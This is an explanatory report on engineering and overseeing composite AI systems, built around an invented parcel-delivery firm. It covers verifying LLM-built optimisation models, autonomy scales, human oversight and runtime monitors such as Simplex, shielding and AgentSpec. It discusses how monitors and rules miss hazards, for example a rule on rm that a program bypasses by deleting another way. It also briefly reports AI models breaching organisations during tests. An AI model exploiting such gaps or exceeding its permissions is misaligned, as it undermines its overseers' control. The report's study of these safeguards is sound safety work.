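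Removing the solver would not fix this. *ConstraintBench* (2026) asked six frontier models to solve 200 optimisation tasks directly. The best model satisfied every constraint in 65.0% of the tasks, and no model found a solution that was both feasible and optimal in more than 30.5%. A solver removes many search and arithmetic errors, but somebody still has to check the problem it is given.

### Checking a formulation without the right answer

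The benchmarks come with reference answers, which the parcel firm won't have in daily use. Li and Hai (2026), in *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models*, instead test how a formulation responds when its numbers change. They record each number's role, such as a capacity or a cost, and work out how any correct formulation must respond. For example, raising a capacity must never make the best plan worse. In the invented van problem, one of their tests would raise the number of parcels to 10,000. The vans hold 240 in total, so a correct formulation has no solution, but the faulty one returns a plan costing £10,000.

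A simpler test changes a number and flags the formulation if the answer barely moves. It gives false alarms because the answer from a correct formulation often stays the same. On the 100-parcel day, for example, cutting van A's true limit from 120 to 110 doesn't change the answer. Li and Hai's version of this test, modelled on the one from Lian and colleagues, flagged 54.9% of correct formulations. Li and Hai's own tests flagged no correct formulations and caught 56.1% of the core errors they had planted. These tests caught 40.4% of the planted errors that left the optimal value unchanged.

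The tests avoid false alarms only if the numbers are assigned the correct roles. In live use, a language model extracts those roles from the text, and it makes mistakes. When Li and Hai examined flagged formulations that had the right objective value, they traced only 23.2% of the flags to real structural defects, although a further check removed most of the false alarms. The tests also miss a constraint that doesn't affect the answer under any of the changes tried. A full audit takes about 25 short solver runs, few enough to audit every generated formulation, but a formulation that passes may still be wrong.

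Knowing which mistakes are common helps a reviewer decide what to check first. In *FrontierOR* (2026), constraint errors, such as omitted capacities, made up 39.1% of the errors labelled for Claude Opus 4.6. For the newer Claude Fable 5, programming errors were the most common, at 32.0%. A correct formulation can also be too slow to use. Li and colleagues describe a department-relocation problem in which GPT-5.5's formulation gave the right value but took about 178 times as long to solve as an expert's. A firm that plans its routes before the vans leave needs to test solving time on full-size problems.

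### Testing across the interfaces

Changing an input and watching the response also works for the whole composite system. A tester can start by replacing one component with a perfect version. A person reading each delivery note can replace the language model, and measured times can replace the travel-time model's predictions. The firm has measured times only for legs its vans have driven, so the tester has to simulate the rest or send some vans on legs the optimiser wouldn't have chosen.

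Suppose 50 of every 1,000 deliveries miss their promised time. A bad forecast alone causes 20 misses and a misread note alone causes 12. In another 10, both errors occur and either would have caused the miss by itself. The remaining 8 have other causes.

| Replacement (invented) | Missed deliveries per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Perfect forecasts | 30 |
| Perfect reading of notes | 38 |
| Both | 8 |

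Replacing one component removes 20 misses and replacing the other removes 12, but replacing both removes 42. Testers should therefore try combinations, especially since improving one component can make the whole system worse. The results show where improvements would be worthwhile, but not which component was at fault for a particular late parcel.

Perturbation tests add errors of known size to the values at an interface. A tester can raise a route's forecast until the planned shift breaks the nine-hour rule, which gives the kind of margin worked out earlier for one van. Automating this would give the firm a margin for every route. The pattern of the errors matters as well as their size, so tests need more than one pattern. If every forecast rises by 10%, the ranking of routes by driving time stays the same, though some routes may now break the shift rule. Independent errors of up to 10%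 can change the ranking, and can also lead the optimiser to select routes whose driving times are underestimated by chance.

In fault injection, a tester sends a component values that are plainly broken, or plausible but wrong, and checks whether it responds as its contract requires. In the parcel system, a tester might send a forecast in seconds instead of minutes. The contract's upper limit of 180 catches a 20-minute leg, which arrives as 1,200, but not a 2-minute leg, which arrives as 120. Testers can also plant faults to measure how many the checks catch, as Li and Hai did with their formulations. If the firm plants 100 errors and its checks find 60, it can estimate that they would miss about 40% of similar errors in operation.

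Testers should record what passes through each interface even when the final decision looks right. In a study summarised in ACM CAIS's *Accepted Papers* (2026), Mazhar, Suri and Galhotra made controlled changes to the documents entering workflows made up of several AI agents. Checking only the final outcomes missed failures that were visible in the step-by-step traces.

Some errors appear only when components run together. *OptiLoop* (2026) tests a generated optimiser in a short run with the counterpart it must coordinate with, then diagnoses and repairs any fault it finds. On 40 test scenarios, the share of objective values that matched the reference rose from 66.0% with local checks to 93.0%. The basic version took 95 seconds per scenario instead of 51, and reusing lessons from earlier repairs reduced this to 67 seconds.

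### Training a forecaster on the decision

All these tests need a measure of how good the final decision was. One such measure is regret, the extra cost of acting on forecasts instead of the truth. If c is the list of true travel times, ĉ the forecasts, and w(ĉ) the legs of the route that the optimiser chooses from those forecasts, the regret is

c · w(ĉ) − c · w(c)

The first term is the true length of the chosen route, and the second is the length of the best one. In *Smart "Predict, then Optimize"*, Elmachtoub and Grigas proposed training the forecaster to reduce regret instead of prediction error. An invented choice between two routes shows how these aims can conflict.

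| Forecaster | Route A | Route B | Mean squared error | Route chosen | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on prediction error | 33 min | 32 min | 4.5 | B | 2 min |
| Trained on regret | 40 min | 45 min | 134.5 | A | 0 min |
| True times | 30 min | 32 min | | A | |

The forecaster trained on regret is much less accurate, but it ranks the routes correctly, which is enough for the optimiser to choose the best one. Training on regret can help when a forecaster cannot be accurate everywhere, because it puts the remaining errors where they don't change the optimiser's choice.

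Training on regret is awkward because a small change in a forecast usually leaves the route unchanged but occasionally switches it abruptly, so the training procedure gets no indication of which way to adjust. Elmachtoub and Grigas replaced regret with a related quantity that changes gradually and is never smaller than the regret. Marra and colleagues describe other methods that treat the solver as a black box and estimate the direction of adjustment from extra solver runs, which slow training.

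The larger problem is that other components may no longer be able to use the forecasts. A rule that limits routes to 35 minutes should accept both routes, but would reject both if it used the numbers from the forecaster trained on regret. A message to the customer based on the same numbers would give the wrong arrival time. The output no longer meets the contract's definition of driving time, so the contract should describe it as a score for ranking routes under a stated objective. If the firm later decides to minimise fuel or changes which routes are allowed, it may have to retrain the forecaster.

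The firm could keep an ordinary forecaster for the rules and customers and use a separate one for the optimiser, but it would then have to maintain both. It could also train one model on a mixture of prediction error and regret. Either way, it would still need to check limits separately. In the earlier example with ten equal routes, regret is zero whichever route the optimiser picks, so training on regret would not stop a 30-minute route from passing the 28-minute rule.

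### Does symbolic reasoning make a learned system more trustworthy?

Training through a solver or a set of rules is one way to integrate learned and symbolic components more closely. Chiatti, Cochez and colleagues (2026) argue in *The RAIL Principles for Neurosymbolic AI* that such integration makes AI systems more reliable and, ultimately, trustworthy. They say that pipelines of separately designed modules pass errors from one module to the next and offer no formal guarantee for the whole system, whereas built-in symbolic reasoning can put verifiable constraints on the output.

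Richards and colleagues tested part of this claim by comparing ordinary neural networks with neuro-symbolic versions, which passed the same basic network's output to rules written in Scallop, a programming language that lets engineers train a network through the rules. Attack success in the table is the share of a system's original accuracy that an attacker could remove by slightly altering the inputs. The ranges cover different settings for how many lines of reasoning the program considered.

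| Task | Accuracy: neural | Accuracy: neuro-symbolic | Attack success: neural | Attack success: neuro-symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of five handwritten digits | 28.3% | 96.3–96.8% | 99.1% | 10.4–11.3% |
| Number of 3s and 4s in five images | 97.5% | 98.1–98.5% | 31.4% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Everyday objects and animals (CIFAR-10) | 77.2% | 70.8–71.5% | 97.2% | 94.3–97.3% |
| Leaf type | 86.3% | 80.9–85.0% | 60.0% | 67.9–78.6% |
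| Pathfinder | 72.6% | 72.7–73.4% | 71.3% | 97.1–99.0% |
| Spoken words | 86.2% | 84.8–87.7% | 66.4% | 81.0–86.9% |

The gain was largest in adding five digits, partly because the neural network used for comparison had failed to learn the task from unevenly distributed totals. Counting 3s and 4s is a fairer comparison because both kinds of system were accurate, and the rules still made attacks much less successful. In both tasks, the rules exactly described what the system had to do.

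The looser rules for CIFAR-10 identified objects through concepts such as "has wheels", which a photograph of an aeroplane in flight may not show. The neuro-symbolic systems were about six percentage points less accurate on this task, and their stated confidence was a poorer guide to their accuracy. For leaves, Pathfinder and spoken words, attacks were more successful against the neuro-symbolic systems. Richards and colleagues link the Pathfinder result to the shortcut they had found, but they did not compare this system with one that had learned the intended concepts, so the experiment doesn't establish that the shortcut caused the weakness. All the results come from small networks and one programming language, and larger systems may behave differently.

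Marra and colleagues set out to correct technical misconceptions about neuro-symbolic systems. They argue, for example, that engineers can train a network through symbolic reasoning even if the reasoning itself is not differentiable, and that symbolic methods can scale in some settings. These points answer objections to building such systems but don't show that the systems deserve trust. Marra and colleagues are more cautious about trust, noting that a guarantee covers the user's actual requirement only if the formal specification captures it and the network's labels carry the intended meaning. Likewise, a trace of the rules shows how the system got from labels to an answer, but not how the network arrived at the labels.

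*Neuro-symbolic AI for Industrial Configuration* (Valerio, Kogler and colleagues, 2026) describes an industrial case from Siemens in which an assistant turns a customer's request into a product specification. A symbolic engine restricts the language model's output during generation, which guarantees that the product exists in the catalogue and that the factory can make it. The paper treats matching the customer's request as a separate requirement, which the engine doesn't guarantee.

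Using the rules to train the language model, instead of enforcing them as it writes, gives faster answers but only makes the model more likely to follow the rules, not certain to. If training rewards only valid products, the model may also learn to offer the same few regardless of what the customer wants. Valerio and colleagues therefore add a reward for meeting the request, but another language model estimates that reward, so this part of the assessment still depends on a learned component.

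## Deciding what each component may do on its own

A wrong forecast does no harm until something acts on it. When the parcel firm first bought its travel-time model (an invented history), a dispatcher read the forecasts, allowed for any roadworks she knew about and planned the routes herself. Later the firm connected the forecasts to the route optimiser and let vans leave on any route that the rule set passed. The model hadn't changed, but its forecasts now determined how long drivers worked. The team had given it that authority without deciding to, by removing the dispatcher from the process.

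A component's autonomy therefore depends on what happens to its output downstream. To assess it, the team can trace an output through the map of interfaces to the first point where a person or an independent source of information could reject it. The nine-hour rule isn't such a point, because it relies on the forecast. If the van leaves before the forecast reaches such a point, the forecast is in effect a decision.

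*Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes the same shift in a governance framework for AI agents at ExxonMobil. When agents move from advising to acting, their failures become unwanted actions instead of bad advice. The framework also rates the capability of the combined system. In one deployment, separate agents find gaps in drilling data, diagnose the cause and start a repair job. Each handles a bounded task, but together they pursue the goal "find and fix", so the framework rates the combined system higher than any single agent.

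### Writing down who decides

The team should go through the system decision by decision, because a component may deserve more freedom in some decisions than in others. For each kind of decision, it should record who proposes, who may veto, who executes, what happens if there is a disagreement or no answer, and when to ask a person.

| Decision (invented) | Proposes | May veto | Executes | Disagreement or no answer | Ask a person when |
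|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read a delivery note | Language model | Rule set, if a time is outside working hours | Rule set, by turning fields into limits | The field stays blank | A field is blank: a clerk reads the note |
| Forecast a leg | Travel-time model | Optimiser, if the forecast breaks its contract | Optimiser, by using the forecast | Slow estimate from road distance | A route has more than two such legs: the dispatcher reviews it |
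| Send out a route | Optimiser | Rule set or dispatcher | Driver | The optimiser searches again without that route | No plan has passed by 07:00: the dispatcher takes over |
| Postpone parcels | Optimiser | Rule set, for urgent medicines | Dispatcher | Medicines go out and the rest wait | Always |
| Add a collection after departure | Dispatcher | Rule set or driver | Driver | The van keeps its existing route | The dispatcher contests a veto: the depot manager decides |

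No one listed in the table, including the depot manager, may approve a planned shift longer than nine hours. The depot manager can send a second van instead.

*Architecting Agentic Communities using Design Patterns* (Milosevic and Rabhi, 2026) proposes a more formal version, in which obligations, permissions and prohibitions attach to roles that either a person or an AI component can fill. Each delegation can be traced back to whoever is ultimately responsible. In the paper's design for matching patients to clinical trials, software agents assess eligibility, but physicians make the final decision on enrolment.

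The "no answer" column has to separate two cases. If the solver proves that no permitted plan exists, more computing time won't help, and someone must postpone a parcel or relax a limit. If it only runs out of time, a good plan may still exist, and the firm could extend the search or use a simpler method.

The team should also decide in advance which limits may be exceeded. Otherwise a programmer may decide without realising it. Suppose the code replaces the shift limit with a penalty of £20 per hour of overtime and sets a penalty of £30 for each postponed parcel. The optimiser will then schedule an hour of overtime to avoid postponing one parcel, although nobody responsible for drivers agreed to that trade.

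Deadlines can also shift authority from people to components. If a route goes out automatically when the dispatcher hasn't replied by 07:30, the optimiser makes the final decision whenever the dispatcher is too busy to reply in time.

Runtime checks and access limits must also restrict the software to what its written permissions allow. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its AI models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests.

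### Who prevails in a disagreement

Suppose a rule says that pharmacy parcels must arrive before noon, and a pharmacist writes, "Closed this morning for a funeral, please come after 2." The language model interprets the note correctly and proposes an afternoon delivery, which the rule forbids.

If rules always take priority, the van arrives at a locked door. Giving rules priority still has advantages. People can read the rules in advance, and a bad output from a learned component can lead only to actions the rules permit, as when the planner in the Towers of Hanoi example restricted the learned model to legal moves. But a rule can also take priority when it shouldn't, as the rule that suppressed braking did in the Tempe crash.

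People also learn to evade rules that block exceptions they need. A clerk might relabel the pharmacy parcel as ordinary to get it onto the afternoon van, and the parcel would then lose every other protection for medicines. *Trustworthy Orchestration Artificial Intelligence by the Ten Criteria with Control-Plane Governance* (Kang, Yang and Amin, 2025) proposes a formal route for exceptions, with approval in advance, a time limit and a log entry. A clerk could then lift the noon rule for the pharmacy for one day and leave it in force for everyone else.

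The second arrangement lets the learned component override a rule if it states a reason. This would get the pharmacy's parcel delivered, and it suits circumstances that nobody foresaw when writing the rule. However, a language model's written explanation can misrepresent how it reached its answer. A stated reason is more useful if someone can check it independently, for example because it quotes the words in the note that justify the change.

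High overall accuracy is a poor argument for giving a component this power. Imagine a choice between two answers in which the model is right 98% of the time, the rules are right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent. They disagree in 2.96% of cases:

0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 × 0.99 = 0.0296

The model is right in only about a third of the disagreements (0.98 of the 2.96 percentage points), so letting it override the rules would make the system worse. The firm therefore needs to measure accuracy on the disagreements, separately for each rule, because the model may be much better than one rule and much worse than another.

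In the third arrangement, a person arbitrates. A clerk can ring the pharmacy and get information that neither component has. This works well for a few cases a day, but the person can end up approving cases without reviewing them. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) lists "meaningless rubber stamping" among the open problems for systems that ask users only for approval. If the parcel firm's dispatcher has 20 minutes to approve 30 routes, she has 40 seconds for each, and a route may have more than 30 stops.

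An approval rate of 99.8% could mean that the routes are excellent or that the dispatcher isn't checking them. The firm can find out which by testing the dispatcher with planted faults, as it does with its automatic checks, provided that a safeguard stops the faulty routes from reaching a driver.

The choice should vary by decision. Limits that protect people from injury are good candidates for rules that always take precedence, with narrow exceptions where they are defensible. Overrides suit decisions that the firm can check and reverse before anyone is harmed. Arbitration is worthwhile when cases are rare, the person has time, and a phone call or a look at the street could settle the matter.

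### Human oversight in the EU AI Act

*Article 14* of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively and intervene while they are in use. The oversight measures must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

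As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand the system's capacities and limitations, monitor it and notice anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state

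The EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match from remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, before anyone acts on it. The Act allows exceptions in law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where EU or national law considers this requirement disproportionate.

The requirement for a safe state needs careful thought in a composite system because stopping one component doesn't stop the others. If the dispatcher switches off the travel-time model at 06:30, the optimiser may keep using the model's last forecasts until they expire. The stop procedure has to cover every step from the model to the van and include what the drivers do next.

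*Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the duty to enable awareness of automation bias falls awkwardly on providers, because many of the bias's causes, including workload, training and working conditions, are under the deployer's control. Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, but Article 14 doesn't give them the same duty to enable awareness. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will just add a notice about the bias. Such a notice would do little for a dispatcher with 40 seconds per route. They argue that the law should instead require measures that reduce the bias.

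They also warn against overcorrection. A provider worried about automation bias might design displays that encourage people to doubt the system, which might lead them to reject good outputs. The parcel firm's test should therefore include sound routes as well as faulty ones, and count how many sound routes people reject.

### The ten-criteria proposal

Kang and colleagues want software to enforce this kind of oversight. Their design has a control plane, a central layer that carries all messages between components. Four of the ten criteria the layer must meet directly concern authority. People must be able to supervise or override critical decisions. Machine-readable policies must define what each component may do. Symbolic reasoning must check the outputs of learned models. The system must flag cases that are uncertain or beyond its knowledge for a person to review.

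One of their examples follows a recommendation to change a patient's dose of a blood-thinning drug. The control plane first checks the format and medical codes of the message. It then compares the learned model's recommendation with clinical rules and known drug interactions, and finds a policy that requires two clinicians to review such changes. It holds the pharmacy order until that review is complete, records the approval, and then sends the order. If the pharmacy software doesn't respond, staff receive a notification and enter the order by hand.

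All of this is a proposal, and the hospital and banking examples are only illustrations. Kang and colleagues leave case studies, automated compliance checks and the overhead of the tamper-evident records to future work. The case for the design rests on its logic, which is fairly good on one point, because if every order must pass through the layer, a component can't skip approval by contacting the pharmacy directly.

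The logic is weaker on the quality of the approval, because the control plane can verify that two clinicians signed but not that either thought about the dose. Kang and colleagues cite research in which human oversight often failed in practice, and they propose making it mandatory at runtime. That helps if the review was missing, but much less if the reviewer was tired or rushed. A central layer also concentrates risk, since one wrong policy would apply everywhere.

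### Scales of agent autonomy

Researchers have published several scales for describing how much freedom an AI agent has. Feng and colleagues base theirs on the user's role, while Zheng and colleagues grade what an organisation permits.

| Level | Feng and colleagues: the user's role | Zheng and colleagues: what the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator, who directs the work and calls on the agent for help | Carry out a single task when a person calls it |
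| 2 | Collaborator, who shares the planning and the work | Advise, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Consultant, who gives feedback while the agent leads | Act under supervision, with approval, a way to undo the action or other mitigation |
| 4 | Approver, who resolves blockages and signs off consequential actions | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval of each step |
| 5 | Observer, who can watch and use an emergency stop | Run operations under policies that people set beforehand |

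The level numbers on the two scales aren't interchangeable. On the first scale, a consequential action at level 4 needs the user's signature, but on the second it may go ahead without one. A contract or purchasing document that specifies "level 4" must therefore name the scale.

Both papers separate autonomy from capability. A highly capable agent may have to ask before every step, and a simple one may run unattended on a narrow task. Feng and colleagues also allow the "user" to be another AI agent. This helps describe composite systems, but under this definition a system could have an approver at every interface without any person being involved.

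Zheng and colleagues hold two deployed systems one level below what their capabilities would allow. The drilling-data system may act under supervision, because staff can check its results against reliable records and reverse its repairs, though a careless repair could still corrupt other data. The other system, which helps engineers run oil and gas wells, may only advise, because there is no independent reference for checking its conclusions and nobody can easily undo installing the wrong equipment down a well. The paper describes these choices without measuring whether they prevented any harm. Still, it is easy to ask the paper's two questions of each row in the parcel table, whether someone can check the output and whether someone can undo the action.

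A third scale, in *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025), runs from 0 to 5. From level 3, the agent itself can decide when to hand control back to a person. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) places the agents in its study at level 2. They could send email, run commands and manage files, but couldn't reliably recognise when a task was beyond them or when to defer to their owner. If other language models share this weakness, a firm shouldn't rely on the component to decide when to ask for help. The parcel table instead uses triggers that other parts of the system can detect, such as a blank field or a missed deadline.

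Methods for measuring autonomy are less developed than definitions of it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) found no standard way to classify or measure an agent's autonomy, and *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that most evaluations of autonomy still rely on capability benchmarks. Feng and colleagues suggest running an agent on a task without help, then adding help in stages until it reaches a target success rate. This would show how much help the agent needs, but the organisation would still have to decide how much freedom to permit. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) argues against the top level of autonomy because people cede more control as autonomy rises.

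### Widening autonomy on evidence

Suppose the parcel firm wants to stop having a clerk check every delivery note. It can first let the language model read the notes while the clerk continues to check them, and count the readings that would have caused a failed delivery if nobody had corrected them. If each case fails with probability p and the cases are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for small p gives

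p ≈ 3 / n

If 300 independent cases produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence (the rule of three). To support a limit of 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 independent cases without a failure.

At 1,000 notes a day, the firm would have 30,000 cases in a month. At 30 routes a day, collecting that many cases would take 1,000 working days, or about four years. The firm can therefore justify autonomy much sooner for frequent decisions than for rare ones. It also has to consider the consequences when setting an acceptable failure rate, since a 1% rate at 1,000 notes a day means ten failures daily.

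The firm must fix the length of the trial in advance and count every failure. Restarting the count after each failure until a clean run appears would prove very little, because a component that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing any one run of 300 cases without failure, but a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 20 runs. If one failure occurs, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, so a 1% limit needs roughly 474 cases in total.

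Independence is often the weakest assumption. Ten days with 30 routes each give 300 routes, but bad weather affects all 30 vans at once. If all the routes on a day succeed or fail together, the firm has only ten independent cases, and ten days without a failure only put the failure rate below about 26%.

How much a clean record shows also depends on how thoroughly people checked for failures. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, which gives the same rule for medical trials, advises readers to ask how thorough the detection methods were and how long the patients were studied. If the parcel firm's checks find only 60% of failures, 300 apparently clean cases support an upper limit of about 1.7% on the failure rate, not 1%.

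*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that logs with too little detail about the type of each failure can lead to dangerously optimistic claims, even when assessors try to use them cautiously. Salako and Muhammad also point out that a safe outcome after an intervention doesn't show that the intervention was necessary. If the dispatcher changes a route and the day goes well, the firm still doesn't know whether the original route would have failed. It can estimate this by simulating the original route with that day's driving times, though the estimate is only as reliable as the simulation.

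The firm can let a component do more on its own before all the evidence is in. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) describes a staged argument for aircraft. Certification requires enough confidence to operate a small fleet for the first six months, and if there are no failures, that record supports operating a larger fleet for the next six. The parcel firm could drop the clerk's check in one district, keep sampling the notes there, and extend the change to other districts if the results stay good. The first district needs to resemble the later ones, because a clean record in town is weak evidence about farm addresses.

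Changing a component can invalidate the count, because the earlier cases came from a system that no longer exists. A retrained language model may fix old errors and introduce new ones. A change to another component can also matter, as when a new optimiser sends vans to districts that the travel-time model's record doesn't cover. Feng and colleagues propose certificates for an agent's maximum level of autonomy, which would need renewal after a change to its tools, model or environment.

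Discarding all the old evidence can be wasteful. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) offers a way to keep part of it. Its example is a self-driving car that moves from winter to summer conditions, with 90% prior confidence that summer is no more dangerous. Under the paper's cautious assumptions, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios can replace only about 120 summer ones. The car's software stays the same, and the paper leaves system changes to future work, so the example doesn't show how much old evidence would count for a retrained model.

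After a substantial change, the parcel firm's safest course is to bring back the clerk's check and start a new count. Zheng and colleagues design their permissions to allow this kind of step back, from acting under supervision to advising, without a new capability assessment. The firm can only take that step if it still has clerks who know how to read the notes.

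## Runtime checks and fallbacks

A runtime monitor can suspend a component's authority for a single decision, whereas bringing back the clerk suspends the language model's authority over every delivery note until a new trial ends. The monitor checks outputs while the system runs, and when one fails, it blocks that output or hands over to a fallback. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority. A learned controller proposes what to do, but the monitor controls whether it can affect the physical system.

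The same arrangement can protect people when a human is in control. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. His F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. A collision-avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The system worked without information about why the pilot had stopped flying, so the approach also appeals to engineers who cannot prove how a learned component will behave.

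### Simplex: a simple controller behind a complex one

The Simplex architecture pairs a complex controller, which performs well but offers no guarantee, with a simple one that engineers have proved safe. Crenshaw (2008) summarises the 2001 article in which Lui Sha described it. The system repeats three steps:

1. The complex controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor works out whether the simple controller could still keep the system within its limits after that action.
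3. If it could, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.

A check that only tested whether the system is within its limits now would detect problems too late to prevent them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but cannot stop in time. Engineers therefore work out the recoverable states, from which the simple controller can keep the system within its limits indefinitely. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) describes a common way to set the switching point, which is to shrink the set of recoverable states by the maximum amount the state could change before the next check.

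In an invented extension of the parcel system, vans report their position every Δ minutes, and the fallback is to drive straight back to the depot. Suppose a driver has worked t minutes and is r minutes from the depot. By the next report, the van could be another Δ minutes away. To protect the nine-hour limit (540 minutes), the monitor must send the van back now if

t + Δ + (r + Δ) > 540

With a van 50 minutes away and a report every 30 minutes, the latest safe time to carry on is 7 hours 10 minutes into the shift. Hourly reports would bring that forward to 6 hours 10 minutes. Less frequent reports therefore reduce the number of deliveries even on days when nothing goes wrong.

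If the proof holds, the system stays within its limits whatever the complex controller does. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers don't have to repeat the proof when they change the complex controller, which helps if that controller is a model they often retrain. The researchers still want some confidence in the controller, even with the monitor in place. The guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs significantly from the mathematical model in the proof. For the van, the main assumption is that r is right. If r comes from the travel-time model and that model underestimates a flood, the van will be late and the monitor will also send it back too late.

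*An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) identifies choosing the switching rule as the hard part. Its method computes every position a vehicle could reach in the near future and switches controllers if any of them overlaps with an obstacle or another vehicle's possible positions. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) derives each component's switching rule from that component's contract, so a team that has already written down its components' assumptions can reuse them.

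The simple controller can also be hard to prove safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replace the advance proof with further checks during operation. In one case study, groups of F-16s controlled by neural networks provably avoided collisions, even though the networks occasionally issued unsafe commands.

### Shielding: deriving the check from a specification

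Shielding computes a runtime check from a formal specification. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues developed it for systems that learn by trial and error from rewards (*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, 2017). Engineers write the safety requirements in temporal logic, which adds terms such as "always" and "next" to ordinary logic. They also supply a simplified model of everything the environment might do.

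A program then treats the problem as a game. On each turn, the environment makes any move the model allows, and the controller responds. The program finds all the states from which the controller can avoid ever breaking a requirement, whatever the environment does. The resulting shield blocks any action that could take the system outside those states.

In their example, a controller learns to run a 100-litre hot-water tank cheaply. Up to 2 litres a second flow in while the valve is open, and between 0 and 1 litre a second flows out. The valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds, and the tank must never overflow or run dry. The shield stops the controller from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres and the level must stay below 100. An alarm at 99 litres would come too late to close the valve.

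The shield can sit before the learner, giving it a list of safe actions to choose from, or after it, replacing an action only when the action is unsafe. A shield placed after the learner also works with a controller that cannot be retrained. Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the specification and blocks only actions that could lead to a violation under the model. Both results depend on the environment staying within that model. If a burst of pressure raised the inflow to 3 litres a second, opening the valve at 93 litres could overfill the tank. Allowing for 3 litres a second in the model would prevent this, but the shield would block more actions. More recent work, such as *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), covers probabilistic guarantees.

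A learner can come to depend on its shield. When the shield replaces an unsafe action, engineers can penalise the learner for choosing it or give the learner the replacement's reward. If they give it the reward, the learner never has to learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield always replaces them with safe ones. A penalty discourages unsafe actions but doesn't guarantee that the learner will stop choosing them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore keep the shield on after training.

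The parcel firm could create the same dependence if it judged its language model by successful deliveries, because the rule set and the clerk correct the times the model misreads. It should instead score the model's readings before they are corrected, and track how often the checks intervene. If that rate climbs while deliveries still go well, the model is getting worse and the checks are catching its errors before they affect deliveries.

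### Rule engines for language-model agents

Simplex and shielding both need a model of what could happen next, and nobody has one for an agent that sends email or writes and runs code. Rule engines only check proposed actions against written conditions. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides a small language for such rules. Each rule specifies a triggering event, the conditions to check and the response. For example, before an agent transfers money, a rule can check whether the recipient is a verified family member and, if not, require the user's confirmation. Other responses are to stop the agent, run a prepared action or have the language model re-evaluate the action.

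The engine guarantees that the response follows whenever the event occurs and the conditions hold. This prevents harm only if every dangerous action passes through the engine, the conditions recognise it and somebody has written a rule for it. A condition that looks for the delete command `rm`, for instance, would miss a program that deletes the same file another way. Harm can also build up over many steps that each look acceptable. *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (Cruz, 2026), a position paper without comparative measurements, argues that runtime checks should therefore consider an agent's whole history.

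Wang and colleagues report that AgentSpec stopped over 90% of unsafe code executions. They gave a code-writing agent 750 risky instructions, 30 in each of 25 categories, and checked its code against rules that people had written from descriptions of the risks. The agent tried to run code in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of them, or 79%. In two categories, the agent's 58 programs didn't contain the requested fault, so there was nothing to flag. Excluding those, the rules flagged 333 of 364, or 91%. Of the 31 programs the rules didn't flag, 22 were in a category about code that leaks secrets through indirect signs such as timing.

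People judged 17% of the flagged programs harmless and let them run. Every instruction in this test was risky, so the result doesn't measure how often the rules would interrupt ordinary programming.

A second test, with a household robot, did include safe tasks. The rules cut the share of hazardous tasks the robot completed from as much as 79% in a category to zero in all ten categories, but its success rate on safe tasks also fell, from 58.6% to 54.3%. In a third test, a self-driving system obeyed the law in all eight scenarios, but the rules came from earlier work on the same kind of violations. Even if the scenarios were independent samples of real driving, eight successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31%, at 95% confidence.

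The same paper shows that a rule can easily omit a hazard. The driving rules written by OpenAI's o1, a leading model at the time, prevented violations in only five of the eight scenarios. One rule limited the car's speed in fog or rain, but only in the fast lane. Some rules for the code agent protected only the files named in the examples o1 received. Other rules were too broad. A ban on pouring any liquid, for example, would stop the robot from watering a plant.

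People leave similar gaps. The parcel firm can look for them by checking which rule would stop each unsafe control action in its hazard analysis. An action without a rule needs either a new rule or a written reason for accepting the risk.

### What the GURU ablation measured

Researchers can test a symbolic check more directly with an ablation, in which they remove the check and measure what changes. In *GURU*, Grosvenor, Zemlyansky and colleagues (2026) describe a system for engineering simulations in which learned models propose actions, a rule engine checks them against hard limits and a validated physics program makes the final decision. They report at one point that disabling the symbolic constraints lowered what they call "compliance" by 13 points.

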